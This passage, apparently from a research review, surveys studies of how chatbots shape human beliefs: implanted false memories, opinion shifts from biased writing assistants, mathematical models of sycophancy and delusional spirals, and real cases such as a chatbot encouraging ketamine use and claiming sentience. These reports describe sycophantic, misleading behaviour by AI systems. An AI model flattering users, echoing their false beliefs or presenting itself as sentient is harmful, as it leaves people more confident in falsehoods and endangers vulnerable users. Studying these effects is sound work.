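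The chatbot group's total number of false memories remained constant, as Chan and colleagues emphasize, but the control group's memories got worse by themselves. The difference between the groups therefore shrank from about 26 points to 16, or from roughly 1.2 standard deviations to 0.7. People in the chatbot group presumably forgot things too, so some of the false memories from the chatbot may have faded while ordinary mistakes replaced them. Even so, a gap of 16 points is substantial a week after a conversation of ten to twenty minutes. The chatbot group was also still more confident in its false memories than the control group was.

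In a second study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article, and some groups then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading summary increased false memories, and a misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. The study tested only immediate recall, and the material had no particular importance to the participants (PsyPost, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). In both studies, the researchers had set up the chatbots to mislead, so an ordinary assistant that makes an occasional mistake would probably do less damage per conversation.

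### Opinions absorbed while writing

People can also pick up a model's views without asking it anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue and was prompted to favor social media, another had one prompted to criticize it, and a third wrote without an assistant. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion about as far in the other direction (d = 0.19). Both effects are small. A d of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen person from the favorable-assistant group would be more favorable than one from the unassisted group about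 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced (10% of those whose view it supported and 30% of those whose view it opposed). Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so most had not simply let the assistant write the post.

A larger follow-up study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had much the same result on questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. The paper, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. Dolan (2026) reports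 in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the same arguments had less effect when shown as a static list, so exposure to new arguments doesn't fully explain the shift.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Reactive Writers*. People who write with such an assistant tend to start by evaluating its suggestion instead of forming a thought of their own. They feel in full control because they can always edit the text, but the suggestion has already set the subject.

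These experiments are evidence of unnoticed influence, not of false belief, because an opinion on the death penalty is not a factual error. They also measured opinions right after the writing, in the 2026 experiments with a survey at the end of the task. In 2023 the first team was still studying how long the shift lasts, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*.

### When the lasting influence is a correction

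The strongest evidence that a conversation with a model can change beliefs for months comes from an attempt to correct false ones. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later.

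Participants rated their belief only after setting out their evidence, and they rated the AI's restatement of their account, which often included that evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026), a replication, points out that a person could therefore give a lower rating because she accepted that her particular reasons were wrong, while still believing the conspiracy was real.

The narrow reading is nearly as interesting as the broad one for the question of durability, because giving up specific false claims for two months is still a lasting change. That change is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people become unwilling to revise their beliefs once they are certain, since these participants already held a view and could defend it.

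The longest follow-up in any of these experiments is two months, for beliefs that an AI corrected. The longest for errors that an AI introduced is one week, in Chan and colleagues' study. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 on false memories, inherited bias and writing assistants all tested people in the same session, so they can't show whether the errors are gone by the following month.

Research ethics may partly explain the short delays. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of social chatbots that made false statements about health and nutrition, the researchers took several steps to make sure that no participant left with a false belief from the experiment. Such precautions protect participants but prevent researchers from measuring how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Studies in which an AI argues against conspiracy theories don't need them, which may be why the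 effects of corrections have been tracked for longer than the effects of errors.

### Warnings and corrections

Warning people before they use an AI seems to somewhat reduce the errors they make after it is gone. In their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute repeated the tissue task and told some participants beforehand that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. In one experiment with 198 people, the warned group got about 14% of the critical pictures wrong after the AI was gone, and the unwarned group about 28%. In the next, with 243 people, the figures were 15% and 24%, compared with 6% for people who never had the AI. In that experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was still giving advice, with the two groups getting 32% and 35% wrong.

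The first of the two experiments is the better evidence that a warning reduces the error that remains after the AI is gone. Vicente and Matute draw that conclusion from the last experiment because the unwarned group did reliably worse than people without the AI and the warned group did not, but the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ reliably from each other. Even in the first experiment, the warning had no clear effect on the pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where people leaned the AI's way about as often with the warning as without it.

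Warning people about biased writing assistants didn't stop their attitudes from shifting, according to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," he told Scientific American. Yet *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of about 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade before the conversation made it less persuasive. This may be because people can resist an argument once they know its purpose is to persuade them, but don't see a suggestion in the middle of their own sentence as an argument.

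In Naaman's study, a later warning failed to undo the effect. This is the closest test here of whether a notice can do so, but it concerned opinions. For facts, a general notice isn't specific enough. The woman in Orrin Bay would need a correction that names the date, and even then the error might linger, because people often keep relying on false information after learning it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* tried to counter it by telling participants exactly which statements had been wrong and by using a "truth sandwich", which puts the true statement before and after the false one.

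The conversations about conspiracy theories were corrections of this specific kind, and they worked on beliefs people already held. But they depended on participants stating the belief and their reasons for it, which they did because a researcher had asked. The woman has no reason to raise the date of the footbridge again, since she thinks the question is settled.

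## How an agreeable model raises confidence without adding evidence

If the woman in Orrin Bay brought up the footbridge again, she would probably mention 1913 herself, and a sycophantic chatbot would agree. She would be more confident in the date without having learned anything about it. Batista and Griffiths modeled repeated exchanges like this mathematically, then ran an experiment to see whether the same thing happens to people.

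In their account, a user tells the chatbot a hunch, and it answers with examples that fit. The user takes these for a fair sample and counts each one as independent support. But a chatbot will probably agree with a user who asks whether films are getting longer, and also with one who asks whether they are getting shorter. A list of long films could give every running time correctly and still be poor evidence that films are getting longer, because the question determined which films were listed.

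### Why a crowd of users learns nothing

In an invented example of the mechanism, a hidden rule governs sets of three numbers, and 2-4-6 obeys it. A hundred users consider only two possibilities: a narrow rule, "even numbers that go up by two", and a broad rule, "any even numbers". Each user gives the narrow rule a probability of 60% and the broad rule 40%. The broad rule is true, and one in ten of the sets that obey it also goes up by two.

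Batista and Griffiths assume that people state a hypothesis as often as they find it probable, so of 100 users, 60 name the narrow rule and 40 name the broad one. A sycophantic chatbot shows each user an example of the rule they named. All 60 users who named the narrow rule see a set that goes up by two, such as 8-10-12, and so do four of the other 40 by chance. Such a set is ten times as probable under the narrow rule, so these 64 users' odds on that rule rise from 1.5:1 to 15:1, or about 94%. The remaining 36 see a set such as 14-6-40, which doesn't fit the narrow rule, so they put that rule's probability at zero.

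Average belief in the narrow rule across all hundred users is still 60% (64% of 93.75%), but every user is more certain than before. If the chatbot had ignored their guesses and drawn its sets from the true rule, about 90 of the hundred would have seen a set that ruled out the narrow rule, and average belief in the truth would have risen from 40% to about 91%.

The result holds for any number of hypotheses. Write h for a hypothesis, h* for the one the user states, d₀ for what she saw at the start, and d₁ for the chatbot's example. After the example, her posterior for h is

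p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) ÷ Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ she considers. To get the average posterior, weight this by how often each example turns up. The chatbot draws its example from h*, and users state h* with probability p(h* | d₀), so the example d₁ turns up with probability

Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀)

This sum is the same as the denominator, so the two cancel and leave p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀). Summing this over all possible examples gives p(h | d₀), because their probabilities under h add up to 1. The average posterior therefore equals the prior, so people as a group get no closer to the truth, however many of them talk to the chatbot.

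An individual user who keeps naming the narrow rule, however, keeps getting examples of it. In the invented case, a second example would raise her odds to 150 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. Like the woman whose chatbot echoes her date, she reasons correctly, and her only mistake is about where the evidence came from.

The exact cancellation depends on how people choose what to say. If all hundred users named the rule they thought likelier, they would all see sets going up by two and become 94% confident in a false rule, so the group would move away from the truth. If the likelier rule had happened to be true, the same habit would have moved them toward the truth.

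### Three rounds of 2-4-6

The number puzzle comes from the psychologist Peter Wason, who in 1960 told people that 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers. Most people proposed sets that fit their guess. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would try 8-10-12 and learn that it obeyed the rule. The real rule was simply "increasing numbers", so such tests could never expose the mistake.

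Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supply the sets. In each of three rounds, their 557 participants saw a set, stated the rule as they understood it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right.

In a hypothetical run with invented ratings, a participant sees 2-4-6, types "goes up by two" and rates her confidence at 70. A chatbot instructed to confirm her guess shows her 8-10-12, so she keeps the rule and raises her rating to 80. Then it shows her 20-22-24, and she finishes at 85 with the wrong rule. If the second set had been 14-6-40, she would have had to give up "goes up by two" immediately. She might then have thought of "even numbers", or had no good idea and rated her next guess at 25.

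| How the chatbot chose its sets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing (default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as people with the default chatbot. Most of the people who saw random sets still failed, but the large fall in their confidence shows that they knew it. People with the default chatbot became slightly more confident even though they failed more often.

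Other comparisons are less clear. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find the rule less often with sets that fitted their guess than with sets that contradicted it. The rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven (p = .143). They also call the default chatbot equivalent to the confirming one, but their equivalence test for finding the rule allowed a difference of almost 12 points either way. That is twice the gap between the confirming and contradicting sets, so the test is weak support for the claim. The evidence for an effect on confidence is much stronger. Confirming and contradicting sets left people's confidence 30 points apart. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sets and fell by 15.8 with contradicting ones.

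Uneven dropout may make the random sets look slightly more effective than they were. About 16% of the people given random sets gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those with the confirming chatbot, and people who felt lost may have been the most likely to leave. But even if everyone in that 16% had failed, about a quarter of the group would have found the rule.

A fifth group used a chatbot with instructions to praise their thinking and make them feel intelligent, but no instructions about which sets to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot, so praise alone doesn't explain the default chatbot's poor result.

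A typical participant finished the task in about five minutes and had no personal stake in a rule about even numbers. The effect could be weaker or stronger for political and personal beliefs. Batista and Griffiths note that such beliefs are harder to shift, but also that developers train models heavily to avoid giving offense on those subjects.

### Political opinions and private quarrels

Experiments on real opinions have found a similar pattern. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about four political topics. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a disagreeable one did the opposite. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots also rated themselves further above average in qualities such as intelligence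 and empathy. Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, which is the mistake the mathematical argument depends on, and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of facts and validation. One-sided selection of facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. That fits the number puzzle, where the choice of examples mattered and praise caused no visible further harm. But the chatbots that shifted attitudes had instructions to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models.

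Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people's belief that they were in the right in a quarrel, in three experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. People whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot disapproved. They were also half a point less willing to apologize, make the first move or change their behavior.

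In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in the dilemma of someone whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for how right people thought they were and 1.0 to 1.5 for their willingness to repair the relationship. A warm, humanlike style didn't change either effect, and neither did telling people that a human wrote the reply, although they thought better of replies they believed were human. In messages to the other party, 75% of people apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply and 50% after an endorsing one. The endorsing replies also mentioned the other party's point of view less often, so here too the user saw a biased selection of what there was to consider.

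Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot or a group that used no chatbot, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people contrite. They had found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. The study also did not establish who was right in the real conflicts. The agreeable chatbot would have endorsed participants whether or not they had something to apologize for, and some presumably did not.

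### Advice that pulls people together

Conlon and Schwardmann included the missing comparison, and their results are evidence against the fear that default chatbots push people further the way they already lean. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to save, how much to give a stranger or what a company would earn. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after about three minutes with a chatbot that had been given their leaning.

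The default chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favored the participant's leaning. Even so, talking to it narrowed the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by roughly a fifth. Without a chatbot, that gap was about one standard deviation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the chatbot to widen it.

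Participants with the chatbot were also more confident that they had chosen well. On tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of that confidence was justified.

The remaining 38% of the considerations probably explain much of the difference from the number puzzle. In Batista and Griffiths' model, the chatbot draws everything it says from the user's hypothesis. A chatbot that also mentions objections and useful facts gives the user something to learn from, and people's choices moved closest together where the chatbot raised the most opposing arguments and stated the most facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also know chatbots tend to agree, and discount the agreement. Under Bayes' rule, such a user gives the agreement a likelihood ratio near 1 and updates only on the rest of what the chatbot says. Choices moved together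 less among people who used AI less than once a week, who may not expect the agreement.

When instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning, however, the chatbot raised mostly supporting considerations (77%), and the narrowing almost disappeared. The share of supporting arguments predicted this better than agreement or flattery did. Even then, people ended up no further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. The conversations were brief and mostly about money or abstract games, so the result is more reassuring about ordinary advice than about a quarrel with a sister or the long exchanges in reported cases of delusion.

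Agreement can also be the right response, because the user may be correct, and someone developing an idea for a story usually wants help with that idea. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) summarizes a survey in which Ye and colleagues found that experts consider sycophancy a significant problem but disagree substantially about which behaviors count. A chatbot that says "yes, 1931" because the bridge did open in 1931 isn't being sycophantic, but a user can't tell that from a single conversation.

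### What users reward

People tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Rathje and colleagues' participants consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. A company that trains its models on ratings, or wants customers to come back, therefore has a reason not to reduce sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to fix the problem and call for regulators to require audits before models are released.

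Two later results suggest that the incentive does more to keep models as agreeable as they are than to make them more so. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini: the default with no added instructions, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two instructed to be more agreeable. The accuracy-first version scored lower than the default on average for both satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26), but neither of the more agreeable versions scored significantly better than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

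*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people talked to a chatbot about a problem in their relationships. The chatbot validated them, challenged them, or was a popular model in its default state. Participants liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, but felt they learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer replies to it. The default model had about the same effects as the validating one.

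Low ratings for an accurate chatbot don't prove that people prefer being wrong. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its readiness to disagree, so participants may have disliked only its manner. They also couldn't see how much more reliable it was, because the researchers measured accuracy separately.

The accurate version did not change opinions more often, either. Participants altered their rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. But people were less confident after 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 3.6% with the default. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the revised emails were about equally good across versions. However, both emails were simple complaints, which left little for frank criticism to improve.

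### How agreeable the models of 2026 are

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Three quarters were less sycophantic than the default chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version instructed to encourage people. Average sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. Letting models reason longer before answering made no consistent difference in the three models tested.

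Cheng and colleagues' figures are more alarming, but they come from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's actions or plans 39% of the time, and the 11 models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, and sided with the poster in 51% of forum disputes where the community had ruled against the poster. The widely quoted finding that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans" appears to be the average of these three numbers, in percentage points. The human figure for the forum disputes is zero only because the researchers chose disputes the poster had lost.

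Naveed and Fain's tests of GPT-5.4-mini show that how agreeable a model appears depends heavily on what is measured. Without special instructions, the model matched the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time on questions with two options, where a neutral model would average 50%. When it heard the same dispute from each party separately, it sided with both in 25% of 1,591 cases. When a user said "I really like" a piece of writing, the model's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties. On a test of popular misconceptions, it ended with the right answer 60% of the time after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

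Developers have acted against extreme cases, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update in 2025. Researchers have also reduced sycophancy with further training and by adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs. The flat trend since 2024 suggests that companies have kept models from becoming much more sycophantic but have not made them noticeably less so, at least in the arguments the models offer. Training models to have a pleasant manner may undermine these efforts. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* cites a 2026 *Nature* article by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher whose title reports that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

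Plain instructions help considerably. Naveed and Fain told their accurate version to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. It finished the misconceptions test with 82% of its answers right instead of 60%, and its general knowledge was about the same. Lee describes a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that went along with delusions. A user can type such an instruction, though she may enjoy the conversation less. She can also leave her guess out of the question. If the woman in Orrin Bay asks when the footbridge opened without mentioning 1913, the chatbot may still be wrong, but it won't be repeating her date.

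## How long conversations can end in a confident false belief

If the woman in Orrin Bay keeps mentioning 1913, each agreeable answer changes her confidence only a little, but the changes add up. A delusional spiral is growing confidence in a false belief during a conversation with a chatbot. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated such conversations to see whether a spiral could occur even in a user who has no mental illness and always applies Bayes' rule correctly.

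### One round of the conversation

The user wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views, choosing each as often as she finds it probable, as in Batista and Griffiths' model.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence from the world. One might be a headline saying whether a study found a link between vaccines and autism. The other might be a report of either a sore arm or a severe reaction after a flu shot.
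3. The bot picks something to tell her about this evidence.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

An impartial bot picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply is whichever claim, true or false, most raises her confidence in the view she has just voiced. If she says vaccines are dangerous in a round when the study found no link, the bot can report the severe reaction or falsely report that the study found a link. The sycophancy rate is the share of rounds in which the bot replies sycophantically, and in the rest it is impartial. The bot isn't told which view is true and isn't set up to persuade her of either.

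In the simulations, each piece of evidence points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5. The user starts undecided, at 50%, and each piece of evidence shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward the truth or the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted how many users ever became at least 99% confident in the falsehood, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. That level of confidence requires odds of at least 99 to 1, so a user must hear at least twelve more statements for the falsehood than for the truth, since 1.5 to the twelfth power is about 130.

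### Naive users, truthful bots and suspicious users

A naive user believes that the bot is always impartial. When the bot was impartial, such users almost never reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. Such spirals into false confidence were already significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of 0.1, and grew more common as the rate rose. At a rate of 1, half of the users became sure of the falsehood and the other half sure of the truth, because the bot only echoed what they said.

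Some of this damage comes from invented claims rather than flattery. A bot that made up claims at random also caused spirals, but at every rate above zero it caused fewer than the sycophantic bot. Random errors don't follow the user's opinion, so they don't reinforce it.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They restricted the bot to true statements, so it could flatter only by choosing which truth to report. They also made the user suspect that the bot might be sycophantic. This user starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, and in each round she revises her estimate of the rate together with her belief about the question.

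| User | What the sycophantic bot can say | When spirals exceed the impartial bot's level |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | True or invented claims | From a rate of 0.1, reaching 50% of users at 1 |
| Naive | Only true claims | From a rate of 0.1, but with fewer spirals overall |
| Suspicious | True or invented claims | From 0.1 to 0.5, with a decline from 0.6 |
| Suspicious | Only true claims | From a rate of 0.2 |

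Suspicion protects a user best when the bot flatters her in nearly every round, because she notices that its answers follow her own statements and stops learning from it, so her belief stays near 50%. A bot that flatters her in a third of the rounds is more dangerous, because she correctly concludes that it is often informative and keeps learning from it.

With both remedies in place, spirals were still rarer than among naive users. But a truthful bot misled suspicious users more often than one that could invent claims, probably because flattery is harder to detect in a selection of real facts. Chandra and colleagues compare the bot to a prosecutor who can raise the conviction rate by choosing his evidence strategically, even when the judge knows he is doing it.

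These effects on suspicious users are statistically solid but small. Chandra and colleagues don't give an upper limit on their size, but one follows from the rules of probability. If a user's picture of the bot is right, she can be wrong only about 1% of the times she becomes 99% sure of something. A suspicious user who starts undecided will therefore end up in a catastrophic spiral at most about one time in 99, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues answer that small rates matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

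### How true statements can mislead

Chandra and colleagues simulated the most surprising case, a bot that always flatters but never says anything false. The calculation that follows is not theirs, but it uses their settings.

When the user voices the false view, the bot can support it with a true statement if at least one of the two pieces of evidence points that way. Both pieces point to the truth with probability 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%, so the bot can do this in the other 64% of rounds. When she voices the true view, she hears contrary evidence only if both pieces point the wrong way, which happens with probability 2/5 × 2/5, or 16%.

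Let q be her confidence in the falsehood. Since she voices it with probability q, the chance that the next statement favors it is

0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

This is more than one half when q is above 0.34 ÷ 0.48, or about 71%. Above that point, the bot's statements push her further into the falsehood on average, even though every one is true, while below it they tend to lead her back to the truth. If we carry the calculation through to the 99% line, about 15% of naive users who start undecided end up in a catastrophic spiral, compared with fewer than 1% with an impartial bot.

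The 71% figure depends on her voicing each view in proportion to how strongly she believes it. Someone who always states the view she thinks is more likely would reach the tipping point at 50%. Real people are probably closer to this second type, since few argue the other side three times in ten.

The user's initial belief matters even more. If she initially gives the falsehood a 23% chance, she has about a 1% chance of a catastrophic spiral with this bot. If she starts at 12%, the chance is less than one in a thousand, about the same as with an impartial bot. She mostly voices the truth, so the bot mostly confirms it. Letting the bot invent claims as well doesn't raise her risk above one in a thousand. Chandra and colleagues say that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates but doesn't change the patterns. For an always-sycophantic bot, though, the added danger seems to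 fall almost entirely on people who are undecided or already lean toward the falsehood.

That makes it harder to apply the model to the most outlandish beliefs. Hardly anyone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the universe is fake. A person might come to believe it through a chain of smaller claims, each of which seems about as likely as not once she has accepted the one before. A model with a single yes-or-no question can't represent such a chain.

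### Other sources, other people and a bot that changes

The simulated user learns about the question only from the bot. If she also reads an impartial source, and it supplies half of the statements she takes in, the tipping point with the always-flattering truthful bot rises from 71% to about 92%. If the impartial source supplies more than 58% of the statements, the tipping point disappears, and the evidence leads her back to the truth on average, however sure she has become. These figures assume that she gives both sources the same weight, which someone who has come to trust the chatbot over her family would not do.

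*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with different mathematics. In its model, the user's confidence changes continuously as one force pulls it back toward the middle and feedback pushes it outward. The strength of the feedback is the assistant's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. Once this product passes a threshold, the middle becomes unstable and belief settles at one of two extremes. Strong outside evidence can bring the user back from the false extreme, but this is much harder if the assistant selects all the evidence to suit her.

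The two models differ on who is at risk. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, the feedback is a product of factors that include the user's taste for flattery, so a user with no such taste is safe. Chandra and colleagues' user has no taste for flattery either, but she still spirals into a confident false belief. The difference comes from the teams' assumptions, and neither team fitted its model to data about real people.

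In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), the same three researchers simulated networks of people who conform to their neighbors while each also talks to a sycophantic assistant. The whole network kept the false belief until a few well-connected people learned the truth and held to it. In this model, friends who use the same kind of assistant and share its error are little help.

Chandra and colleagues' bot also has a fixed sycophancy rate. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a model by Gallacher lets the rate change with the user's satisfaction, which makes spirals develop faster. A bot that was impartial at first could become sycophantic during the conversation, so a user who tested it early would later be wrong to trust that result.

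### Eugene Torres, Allan Brooks and the lawsuits

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office tasks. Chandra and colleagues, citing press reports, write that within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced while talking with a chatbot that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

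Both men eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. The suspicious users in the model do much better. One reason may be that people who notice flattery don't always discount it. In several studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people became more skeptical once they saw that a chatbot was sycophantic, while others accepted the behavior as valid or even welcome. Torres had also cut himself off from the people most likely to contradict him, which in the model's terms left him with fewer sources besides the chatbot.

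The Human Line Project, a nonprofit support community for people who say chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026. By then, press reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes seven lawsuits that two legal organizations filed against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

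Cases that reach a support group, a newspaper or a court show that this kind of harm can happen and how bad it can be, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many people had similar conversations without harm. A complaint in a lawsuit is also an allegation, and a court may not accept its account of what caused a death.

### How common the cases are

"AI psychosis" is a popular name for these episodes, not a diagnosis. In psychosis, a person's grip on reality weakens, and they have delusions or hallucinations such as hearing voices. Many reported cases involve a delusion without the other symptoms of psychosis, so Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions".

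The best count so far comes from Vanderbilt University's medical center and appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. Lee reports that the researchers searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI. They then read the records of those with a diagnosis of psychosis, which left 73 patients. They judged that chatbot use had made psychotic symptoms worse in 28 of them, or 0.013% of all the patients.

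In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot had amplified distorted ideas that the patient already had. In just three cases, it seemed to have set off symptoms in someone who had none before. This roughly matches the model's prediction that most of the danger is to people who already lean toward the false belief, but it is weak support because many other explanations predict the same thing.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 other patients who used chatbots for everyday purposes. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports the suggestion that people in a first episode may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that validates their ideas. But the groups are small, and clinicians may ask more about a patient's recent life when psychosis first appears.

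The 0.013% is probably too low, because a clinician who never asks about chatbots has nothing to record, and because the period includes years when far fewer people used chatbots. The figure also doesn't apply to chatbot users in general, since everybody in the study was already receiving mental health care and many of them may never have used a chatbot. An earlier review of psychiatric case notes, by Olsen and colleagues, found 38 patients whose notes indicated that a chatbot may have contributed to harm.

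Developers could produce better numbers because they have access to the conversations. Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its model Claude are "affective", a category that covers emotional support, advice and companionship. Most of this use is presumably harmless, and the figure is of little help in estimating how common delusions are. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of problems such as suicidal intentions. Moore and colleagues advise caution with any figure that comes from a language model sorting messages, because they found in their own work that a model easily mistakes role-play for sincere belief. They want companies to give independent researchers anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases.

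### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore and colleagues obtained the complete chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, some through their own survey and others through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A language model sorted the messages into 28 categories, and its labels matched the human raters' labels for about 78% of the messages they checked.

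About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and every user at some point treated the chatbot as sentient. Around half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. The most common forms were attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas (37.5% of messages) and summarizing what the user had just said (36.3%). The 70% figure needs careful interpretation because a summary can be a normal way to check understanding and does not necessarily express agreement.

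The median real conversation in the logs had 14 messages, or about seven rounds, while the model's simulated undecided user needs at least twelve rounds. But the users averaged about 250 conversations and 20,000 messages each, and they carried their beliefs from one conversation to the next. Some also tried to carry over the chatbot's persona. One user had a chatbot write a message intended to preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations.

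Conversations went on more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also lasted longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to bring up love or consciousness.

The percentages don't describe ordinary use, because everyone in the sample had suffered harm and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much and stayed well, so equally flattering conversations may be common among people who never become deluded.

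### Whether the chatbot feeds the delusion or only repeats it

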